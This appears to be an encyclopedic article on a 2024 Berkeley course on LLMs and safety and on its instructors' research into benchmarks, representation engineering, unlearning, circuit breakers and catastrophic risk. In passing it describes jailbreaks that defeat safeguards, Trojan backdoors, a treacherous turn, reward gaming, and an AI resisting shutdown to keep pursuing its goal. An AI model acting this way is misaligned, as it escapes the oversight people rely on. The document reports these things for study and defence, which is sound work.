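# The Berkeley course "Understanding Large Language Models: Foundations and Safety" (2024)

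## What was the course, and what record of it remains?

"Understanding Large Language Models: Foundations and Safety" was a computer science course at the University of California, Berkeley. Dawn Song and Dan Hendrycks taught it in spring 2024 under the number CS 194/294-267. Song is a Berkeley professor whose field is computer security, and Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In July 2024, Hendrycks announced that lecture videos were available online.

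A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In the lecture slides *Large Language Models*, Li describes the task as estimating the probability of the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the context before it. In symbols, this probability is p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The model chooses tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and Calvin University teaches the task as classification, with every possible next word as a class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. To produce an answer, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

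A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily useful or safe, so developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Alignment means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for help building a weapon but comply when the user presents the same request as film dialogue. An input that gets around safety training in this way is called a jailbreak. Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

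### Who could enrol

Berkeley uses the numbers 194 and 294 for courses whose subject changes from term to term. In UC Berkeley's *Computer Science (COMPSCI)*, the course catalogue for 2023–24, COMPSCI 194 is "Special Topics" for undergraduates and COMPSCI 294 is the graduate version, each worth one to four units. The double number meant that both groups could take the course, though undergraduates needed consent from the instructors, Song and Hendrycks. The graduate entry lists no prerequisite. Over a 15-week term, the catalogue allows up to four hours of lecture a week for 194 and up to three for 294. These ranges apply to every special-topics course, so they do not show how many units or hours this one had.

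The 267 after the hyphen identifies the topic. COMPSCI C267, a permanent Berkeley course on parallel computing, is unrelated. Credit towards a degree also depended on the topic. Under the rules for the major in UC Berkeley's *Computer Science*, a course had to be technical, carry at least three units and have a letter grade, and some courses numbered 194 did not count. An older edition, from 2018–19, let undergraduates count most graduate courses, apart from a short list and a few 294 classes, and advised them to check each 294 with an adviser.

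The special-topics status also helps explain why so little about the course survives in official documents. The catalogue refers students to the department's announcements each term to find out what any 194 or 294 course covers, and it has no description of what Song and Hendrycks taught.

### The instructors

Song joined the Berkeley faculty in 2007. The catalogue lists her as one of two instructors for COMPSCI 261, the graduate survey of computer security, which covers topics such as access control, firewalls and secure coding. In *Dawn Song*, a short biography for its research training programme, MATS calls her the most cited scholar in computer security. She also directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence.

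Song came to AI safety through that earlier work. In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, she urged the audience to consider machine learning "in the presence of attackers". She argued that the history of cybersecurity shows attackers have always followed new technology. On this view, hostile users are part of the normal conditions in which a system has to work, so a developer who tests a model only on cooperative users misses a large part of the problem.

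Hendrycks, a former doctoral student of Song's, finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 and founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco with Oliver Zhang the same year. He had designed another course before the LLM course.

### Introduction to ML Safety

The earlier course, Introduction to ML Safety, is far better documented than the Berkeley one and is the fullest evidence of how Hendrycks arranged the subject for students. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) presented it on an online forum on 6 August 2022. The names are usernames, and Dan H is Hendrycks. Hendrycks had worked on the course for eight months as a project of the Center for AI Safety.

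In the announcement, the three argued that new researchers make little headway until they understand existing work, and that a long list of papers is a poor way to teach it. Richard Ngo's course AGI Safety Fundamentals already offered what they considered the best conceptual overview. But nobody had made a course on empirical safety research, in which people run experiments on machine learning systems, and no existing course had the lectures, readings and assignments that a university would expect. Their main reason was that most existing material assumed a reader unusually open to the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. They thought it a mistake to assume this of machine learning researchers in general.

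*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* divides the material into seven parts, four of which cover the research areas of robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

| Part | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | One written, one programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | One written |
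| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | One written, one programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; Trojans; detecting emergent behaviour | One written, two programming |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (not yet released); machine ethics | One written, one programming |
| Systemic safety | Improved decision-making; cyberdefence; cooperative AI | None announced |
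| Existential risk | Overview; possible hazards; balance of safety and capabilities; human–AI coevolution (not yet released); review | A final reflection |

The lecture on risk decomposition gives the reasoning that connects several of these parts. It divides a risk into a hazard, the exposure to that hazard, and the vulnerability of whatever is exposed. To reduce the risk from a flood, an engineer can work on the hazard (the river), the exposure (the number of houses on the plain), or the vulnerability (how easily water brings down their walls).

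Robustness corresponds most closely to vulnerability. The course defined it as acceptable behaviour under abnormal, unforeseen or adversarial events. One lecture dealt with worst-case inputs that an attacker chooses, the other with black swans, extreme events unlike anything in past experience. The first lecture included certified robustness, which aims to guarantee mathematically how a network will behave in new situations. It also explained that attacks matter even without a human attacker, because developers often train one model against the scores of another, a reward model, and this training tends to find and exploit any input on which the scores are wrongly high.

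Monitoring, which had the most lectures, covered research that reduces exposure to hazards and lets people identify them before they grow. One topic was Trojans, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, and then behaves as the attacker wants. Students wrote code to detect models that had been tampered with this way. Hendrycks and his colleagues were interested in Trojans mainly as practice for a harder case, the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is in a position to do otherwise. Another lecture covered proxy gaming, where a model scores highly on an imperfect measure of success by doing something its designers did not want.

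The announcement noted that definitions of alignment vary, and it defined the term narrowly as reducing the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. This leaves out some of what the word usually covers, such as a model's failure to do what a user meant. The lecture on honest models centred on the distinction between honesty and truthfulness. A model is honest if its outputs reflect its own internal representations, and truthful if its outputs are true. So a model that repeats a common error from its training text can be honest but untruthful. To test for dishonesty, researchers need some access to the model's internal workings, because comparing its answers with the facts measures only truthfulness. In the programming assignment for this part, students used transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models that others had trained on ethical judgements.

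The fourth area, systemic safety, concerned the world around the AI system. Its lectures covered using machine learning to improve forecasting and institutional decisions, defend computer networks, and lower the chance of conflict between AI systems. The last part of the course was about existential risk, and one of its lectures warned researchers against work that improves safety only as a by-product of making models more capable. The final assignment encouraged students to judge the arguments about AI safety for themselves, in keeping with the decision not to assume at the start that they agreed.

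Students in a summer programme, ML Safety Scholars, tried out the material in 2022. *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety* describes the online course that the Center for AI Safety then ran, which took five hours a week for eight weeks. In one later run, participants chose two of four coding assignments, on deep learning, adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and machine ethics. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer found the course's safety-engineering framework especially valuable. The engineer had no work experience in machine learning, so the praise is more relevant to this framework, which the course borrowed from other industries, than to the technical content.

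Hendrycks and his colleagues had hoped from the start that universities would adopt the course they announced in 2022, and they invited readers to run it at their own. No source shows that the Berkeley course used the same lectures. Some overlap is likely, since Hendrycks titled his post about the Berkeley videos "UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML Safety", but there is reason to expect large differences. The 2022 announcement came out some months before ChatGPT, and of the lectures and assignments it describes, only the ethics exercise mentions language models. A course entirely about LLMs, with a security specialist as its other instructor, would have needed a good deal of new material.

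### The textbook

Readers can easily confuse the Berkeley course with a third teaching project by Hendrycks from the same year, the book *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). The book is meant as an accessible introduction for students, practitioners and other readers. It treats AI safety as a problem for society as well as for machine learning, and draws on engineering and economics. It explains how modern AI systems work and why they are hard to make safe, then covers malicious use, accidents, competitive races between developers, collective action problems, safety standards and international treaties. Taylor & Francis publishes the print edition. The text is free to read online, and an abridged version in three modules is available as a free course on Coursera.

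Hendrycks treated the projects as separate. When he announced the Berkeley videos, he also linked to the textbook's material, but he introduced it with "unrelatedly" and called it a "more conceptual" course, which implies that the Berkeley course was more technical. The book's contents page is therefore not a reliable guide to the Berkeley lectures.

### The announcement and the missing details

That post is the main public statement about the course by someone who taught it. Hendrycks published it as Dan H on the forum LessWrong on 9 July 2024. It is only a few lines long and links to the textbook, a YouTube playlist of lecture videos, and the course site, which is on the web domain of the center that Song directs. A personal list of resources on trustworthy AI also includes the course, under its full number and title, next to Introduction to ML Safety.

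One reader replied to Hendrycks to ask which video covered the foundations of LLMs, remarking that there seemed to be none by "Lukasz". The reader had probably seen that name listed somewhere, perhaps on the course site, for a lecture on foundations. The reader gave no surname, and the thread contains no answer. The lecture may not have been recorded, the speaker may have preferred not to release a recording, or the lecture may never have taken place. The comment is a reason to doubt that the playlist includes all of the course's material on foundations.

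Neither the post nor the resource list includes lecture titles, readings, assignments or enrolment figures. They also don't show how Song and Hendrycks divided the teaching, or how much of the term went to foundations and how much to safety.

Guest speakers are uncertain for the same reason, and two related sources could be mistaken for evidence of who spoke. Class Central's *The Security of Large Language Models* is a catalogue page for a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, which Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department put on YouTube. The subject would have suited the course, but the page does not connect the talk with it. ACTION, a research institute where Song is a co-principal investigator, reported that she had arranged a dozen guest speakers for her online course on LLM agents, planned for September 2024. That report does not show who spoke in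 the spring course.

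## What had the instructors' research shown about measuring models and making them safer?

Song and Hendrycks had both published on the subjects in the course's title, together and separately. Their work from around 2024 came out before, during and after the spring 2024 term. It is included here as background on those subjects, not as a record of what the lectures covered.

### Measuring what models can do

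In September 2020, Hendrycks, Burns, Song and colleagues introduced the benchmark now called MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Models had reached human level on earlier language tests within about a year of the tests' release, and the commonsense tests of the time covered abilities that almost every child has. Developers were training models on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but nobody had measured how much specialised knowledge the models picked up from them.

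MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The tester shows the model up to five solved examples, followed by a new question. The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability. The model gets no extra training on the subject, so the score mostly reflects what it learned from its original training text.

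The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, averaged 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored close to chance. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It could complete a statement of the rules for the order of operations, but it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

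The paper predicted that MMLU would be "an enduring and informative goalpost", but it served as one for only a few years. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists a top score of 92.4% for GPT-5.2 in 2026, which is above the estimated score for experts. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives little help in choosing between the best models when they all score within a narrow range. CodeSOTA recommends MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options per question, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists it under "Legacy Evaluations". MMLU is still used to check that a safety method has not damaged the rest of a model's knowledge.

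Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed a different kind of measure in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, well after the course. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measured this using ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

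| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
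| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Developers often work around the missing memory by having the model reread long documents each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to fail on tasks that build up over days or weeks. They recommended reporting all ten scores because the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They weighted the ten scores equally but accepted that other weights could be reasonable.

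The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system on those tasks with the best tests available at the time. This should stop the measure from going out of date as MMLU did, but it also means that two graders can reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions, rates this one highly for breadth, because existing theory fixed the ten abilities in advance and nobody can quietly drop the ones a system fails. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it.

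On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is for a 2025 model, not a current one. Their definition also hasn't ended the disagreement over what "AGI" means. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both suggested that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

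### Designing for attackers

Song's research was about models that people try to mislead, a situation that MMLU scores don't measure. In her December 2023 talk, shortly before the term, she urged researchers to design AI with attackers in mind. She argued that this becomes more important as AI improves, because attackers gain more from a system that controls more, and misusing a more capable model does more harm.

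Part of her evidence came from adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model produce wrong results. Her group and others had found them for essentially every task and type of model in deep learning. They can be physical objects as well as digital files, and the Science Museum in London holds some of her group's objects in its permanent collection.

Song cited DecodingTrust, a set of tests for LLMs from her own research that covers eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness, under both ordinary and hostile conditions. GPT-4 could do better than the older GPT-3.5 under ordinary conditions but be more vulnerable to attack. Song tentatively suggested that this was because GPT-4 is better at following instructions, including an attacker's. If she was right, a higher score on a capability benchmark is not evidence that a model is more robust.

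She said that attacks had progressed tremendously but defences extremely slowly, and that no effective general defence was available. She ended with a partial answer, a project that Hendrycks had led.

### Representation engineering

That project was *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023), which Song and Hendrycks co-wrote. Representation engineering means reading and changing a model's behaviour through patterns in its internal activity. Zou and his co-authors worked from the top down, looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, while other researchers try to explain a network neuron by neuron. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the field into the same two steps, reading and control.

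To find a pattern for honesty, the researchers gave the model a set of true statements, each under two prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other to be dishonest. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers recorded this vector, h, under both prompts and subtracted one from the other. The statement was the same both times, so most of what remained came from the difference between honesty and dishonesty. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main direction, v, of these differences. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

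To read the model on new text, they computed the dot product h · v, which shows how far the activity points in the honest direction. To control the model, they shifted the activity while it was running:

h′ = h + cv

Here c sets the strength of the shift, and a negative c pushes the model towards dishonesty. In one demonstration, a model normally named Everest when asked about the world's highest mountain, but after a shift away from honesty it said the mountain was in the United States. The opposite shift made a model answer truthfully even when the prompt told it to lie.

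These interventions matter because a reading alone shows only a correlation. The honesty direction separated honest from dishonest examples with over 90% accuracy on examples the researchers had held back. But in a separate experiment on how desirable different situations are, when the researchers strengthened or suppressed the most predictive direction, the model's output changed little or not at all.

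Zou and colleagues tested three sizes of the model Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models averaged 32.3% when scored in the usual way, by the answer they rated most probable, and about 60% when the researchers chose answers by reading a truthfulness direction in the models' internal activity. Shifting that activity raised the middle-sized model's ordinary score from 35.9% to 54.0% but took more than three times the computation. A version trained to produce the shift itself reached 47.5% with almost no extra computation.

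The researchers concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were dishonest about it. The results are better evidence for the knowledge than for the dishonesty. Information about the right answer was present in the network, but misconceptions are common in training text, so a model that predicts text can rate them as probable without anything like an intention to deceive. The honesty detector also gave false alarms when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and a detector for immorality gave them when harmless text contained the words "use the gun".

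### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

In March 2024, during the term, Hendrycks and a different group, which did not include Song, applied these ideas to dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) started from a weakness of refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak can reach it. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. If it works, even a jailbroken model can't provide that knowledge.

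They first needed a way to measure such knowledge without publishing it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions cover topics close to the dangerous knowledge, and experts removed any they judged sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks what an attacker would need, but a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than separate facts.

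The unlearning method, first called CUT and later RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), trains the model on two kinds of text at once. On hazardous text, a forget loss pushes the activity in one layer towards a target. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, a retain loss keeps the activity close to the original model's. The full loss is

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where α sets how much weight the method gives to preserving everything else. In the first version, the target came from contrasting prompts that described the model as a novice and as an expert in a topic. The simplified version uses a random direction instead, as Zou, Phan and colleagues describe in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

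Li and colleagues tested the first version on two open models, in biosecurity and cybersecurity only. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the models' general abilities.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
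| MMLU | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The WMDP scores fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU fell much less. None of three earlier unlearning methods did nearly as well on Zephyr. The one that most reduced the biosecurity score left it at 45.2% and lowered MMLU to 53.7%. Although the average loss on MMLU was small, scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed knowledge. Scores in college biology and computer science held up. Defenders also need the knowledge that was lost, and Li and his co-authors suggested giving approved researchers access to the original model.

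They also checked whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only hidden it. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity recovered the right answers only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that worked on the original Yi model in under 50 steps still failed on the unlearned one after 2,500, but this test used just two questions. The evidence that WMDP measures what it should was better. On 122 biosecurity questions too sensitive to publish, the models scored about the same as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

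### Circuit breakers

The circuit breakers paper followed in June 2024, after the term, again with Hendrycks but not Song as an author. Zou and colleagues extended the approach from particular knowledge to harmful answers in general. Attackers can vary a request in many ways, but the researchers argued that the activity inside the model that produces a harmful answer doesn't depend on how the attacker obtained it, so a defence that acts on this activity shouldn't need to anticipate each attack. Using the division of risk from Introduction to ML Safety, they explained that training against known attacks reduces vulnerability, filters reduce exposure, and circuit breakers remove the hazard.

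The method uses one set of harmful texts and one set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Training changes the model so that its activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original model's, while its activity on the other set stays the same. For harmful text, training pushes the cosine similarity between the new and original activity down to 0, which means the two vectors are at right angles. A similarity of 1 would mean they point the same way. If a jailbreak gets past the model's refusal and a harmful answer begins, the model can no longer produce the activity needed to continue, and the output breaks down.

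The main test used harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, presented both plainly and through nine kinds of attack. An automated classifier labeled whether the model had complied, and people checked the labels. On average, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model, while changing scores for conversation quality by less than 1%. A Mistral model trained against one known attack complied 31.7% of the time. In a separate test with 100 requests for harmful actions by AI agents, circuit breakers cut compliance under attack by more than 80%.

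These are large improvements, but the most successful attack still worked on the protected Mistral model 23.3% of the time. Protection was also weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the training texts. The tests focused on single exchanges, so they give little evidence of how well the protection works when an attacker builds towards a harmful answer over a long conversation.

### The dispute over the results

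Critics on an online forum accused Hendrycks and his colleagues of overselling both methods. They said RMU used elaborate techniques that were no better than simple ones, and pointed out that others had greatly simplified it within days of its release. Hendrycks, writing as Dan H, replied that the simpler version used two terms instead of three in one part of the loss, that it performed the same, and that the paper's numbers were accurate. He thanked the people who found the simplification and offered to make them authors.

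Li and his co-authors had presented their method, RMU, as removing knowledge, and had taken the classifiers' failure as evidence that it did more than hide that knowledge. But after another month of testing, Hendrycks had come to see RMU as mostly a circuit breaker that does "a bit of unlearning". It destroys some information that the model needs in order to use the knowledge, but that information can be recovered. This weakens the original argument for unlearning, which was that a jailbroken model could not reveal knowledge that had been removed.

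One critic predicted that circuit breakers would be no more robust than probing in a fair comparison. A probe is a small classifier that monitors the model's activity and stops the answer if it detects harm, without changing the model. Hendrycks agreed that probing might perform similarly, said he cared more about performance than the style of a method, and offered to run the test. A later version of the paper includes this comparison. The table gives compliance with harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

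| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The critic was largely right about Mistral, where the better probe beat circuit breakers on two of the five tests. On Llama 3, circuit breakers halved the remaining failures. The comparison favours the probes, though, because the simulated attackers didn't know about them and so didn't try to evade them. Either kind of defence also raised the Llama 3 model's refusal rate on ordinary user requests from 2.2% to 6.2%, which the paper reports outside its main results.

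Another critic estimated an 80% chance that someone would find a working jailbreak within three months. Hendrycks thought this showed how differently people judged progress, since he believed that even a defence that survived for more than a day would be a tremendous advance. His own team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, and he had never claimed that the problem was solved. In July 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a modified attack succeeded every time. The attack requires full access to the model's internals, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download. Schwinn cautioned that the result might not apply directly to ordinary use.

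Researchers still use WMDP to test newer safeguards. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which tries to combine erasing knowledge with refusing requests, uses a somewhat smaller version of about 3,700 questions and the same Zephyr model as in 2024. The goal is still for accuracy to fall on WMDP and hold up on MMLU. A low WMDP score shows that a model no longer picks the right answers, but given what Hendrycks conceded about RMU, it doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

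## How did the instructors describe catastrophic risk from AI?

Hendrycks has traced much of the danger from AI to the people and institutions around it, whereas unlearning and circuit breakers change the model itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for a general audience, gives the fullest account. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, and it includes existential risks such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

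The three authors sorted the risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, AI races come from competitive pressure on developers, organisational failures are accidental, and rogue AI comes from the system itself. They didn't claim every outcome was likely, and some of their scenarios are mutually exclusive. They gave no probabilities for the four categories, but they thought a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks covered the same four subjects in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

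### Malicious use

When many people have access to a dangerous technology, misuse by one of them can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues applied this to engineered pandemics, citing an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create a new pathogen. They reasoned that the chance of a devastating attack is proportional to this number. AI assistants could greatly increase that number by giving more people the skills.

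In one of their examples, a small change made a useful system dangerous. In 2022, researchers took an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs and altered it to reward toxicity. It generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. These were only designs, and an attacker would still have had to make the chemicals. The pandemic argument has a similar gap, because the 30,000 people have both skills and access to equipment, and an assistant supplies only the skills. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the gap to narrow, since the cost of making custom DNA was halving about every 15 months.

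They wanted developers to offer the most dangerous systems only through cloud services, after checking who the customers were. They also wanted developers to remove biological abilities from general-purpose models, as the WMDP researchers later tried to do, and companies to be legally liable for harm from their AI. But they warned that a government could overreact. If it limited AI to a few trusted groups and watched everyone to prevent terrorism, it could use the same powers to make its rule permanent.

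### Competitive races

A developer who knows an AI system is dangerous may still build it because a rival might. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined military leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they build them, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10% risk. If two rival states both build the weapons, neither gains much of an advantage, and the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, assuming the risks are independent.

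Companies can make the same kind of mistake. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. The car reached customers ahead of schedule, but its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision.

Another argument, about the longer term, was based on evolution. Natural selection requires individuals to differ, to pass on their characteristics, and to spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many kinds, build new models from successful old ones, and copy some far more than others. Competition may then favour systems that gain influence at people's expense, even if nobody intends this. For example, an AI that breaks the law when it can avoid getting caught has more options than one that never does, so it may make more money.

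Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that although people can choose to copy safe systems, some companies will choose the less safe product if safety makes a product less competitive. How far this is true depends on the rules companies face, which the proposed remedies aim to change. Regulators would hold all developers to the same standard, so that careful companies don't lose out. States would make verifiable agreements, and people would keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Eventually, countries might develop advanced AI together in a public project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

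### Organisational failures

Disasters also happen without enemies or much competition. In 1979, workers at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk made a procedural error and neglected safety equipment, and anthrax escaped and killed at least 66 people. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact.

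In one example from AI, OpenAI researchers training a model to write helpful, uplifting text accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying their code. Training then lowered the reward instead of raising it, and overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The consequences were minor, but the training ran for hours before anyone stopped it.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that organisations should concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They recommended the Swiss cheese model, which the earlier course, Introduction to ML Safety, also used. In this model, every layer of defence has holes, but a failure that gets through one layer may be stopped by the next. The layers include information security and red teams of outside experts who try to make a system fail. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommended that companies appoint a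 chief risk officer and have at least 30% of their research scientists work on safety. Companies would measure a model's general abilities alongside its safety, to identify safety gains that are only a by-product of greater general ability, which the earlier course had warned against.

### Rogue AI

A rogue AI is a system that pursues goals against human interests and that people can't control. The paper described this category as more speculative than the others. One way a rogue AI could begin is through proxy gaming, which OpenAI researchers saw in 2016 when they trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly. It scored more this way than it would have by racing, although it never finished the race and sometimes set its boat on fire.

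A badly chosen goal is much more dangerous in a system that has power. The argument that AI systems might seek power has three premises:

1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still be attractive to use.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over people.

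Hendrycks and colleagues called these premises plausible but not certain. They supported the third with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it the goal of survival. The example shows what would be rational for an agent that cares only about its task, but not that training produces such agents.

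Their remedies included keeping AI away from open-ended tasks in the real world and from infrastructure where a shutdown would be very disruptive. They also proposed that countries jointly control an off-switch for AI systems, and called for more research on honesty, representation engineering and the removal of hidden abilities.

### How one scenario crosses the categories

The four causes can lead to one another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks its model, and a malicious group obtains it. In the paper's bioterrorism story, a start-up gives a biological AI model to approved researchers, the model leaks within weeks, and extremists use it to engineer a virus after years of failed attempts.

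The division into categories is useful for finding places to intervene, even though it would be arbitrary to put this disaster in only one of them. Common safety rules could reduce the pressure to race, better security could prevent the leak, and a model without the relevant biological abilities would be less useful to the extremists. If all of these failed, health authorities that tested wastewater for pathogens might still detect the outbreak early.

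### Song's emphasis on evidence

Song shared the concern about catastrophe but put more weight on establishing how large each risk is. In September 2024, after the course, she and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that responded to disputes such as the one over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models. They argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk could do more harm than good.

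The instructors recommended measuring marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. For biological weapons, this means asking how much further an attacker could get with a model than with a search engine. Researchers can test that, whereas the claim that AI could multiply the number of capable attackers is only a forecast.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended acting before the results were in. They wanted more transparency from developers, laboratory tests for dangerous abilities, reports of harm in the real world, and stronger defences in society. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions to policy responses in advance. Two experts who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could still agree on what a government should do if it does.

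Song (2024) presented the proposal in a short October 2024 talk, *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*. She noted that "many of us" had signed a statement on the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI, but she also wanted to reduce risks "while fostering innovation". She counted about 120 federal AI bills and 600 state bills, and warned that ad hoc regulation could waste the chance to prevent a disaster. She still supported some regulation, saying that voluntary transparency reports were not enough.

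Both instructors supported red teams, transparency, international cooperation and better defences outside the model, and both took present harms seriously as well as extreme ones. They differed mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted developers to make a positive case for safety before training a model, and regulators to act before a catastrophe. They favoured slow development until existential risk was negligible, for example under 0.001% per century, though they didn't explain how to measure a risk that small. The proposal that Song co-wrote puts the burden on policymakers who want far-reaching measures. If nobody had shown a model to be either safe or dangerous, the first approach would hold it back, while the second would probably let it proceed under observation.

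### Criticism of the account

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is an oil and gas engineer's review of Hendrycks's Introduction to ML Safety, not the Berkeley course. The engineer thought the lectures on existential risk relied on the opinions of famous people and lacked concrete threat models, meaning accounts of the steps from current systems to disaster. The engineer found AI weapons the clearest example, but had more trouble seeing how deceptive or persuasive AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. The engineer also conceded that very specific scenarios can narrow people's thinking.

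Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course and later co-wrote the overview of catastrophic risks, replied in notes within the review. On the missing threat models, Woodside said that part of the course was incomplete and should be ready by the end of the autumn. The engineer also questioned the relevance of cyberdefence, and Woodside answered that someone could steal a responsible developer's model and use it irresponsibly. Another complaint was that making image classifiers robust seemed no different from making them more capable. Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate.

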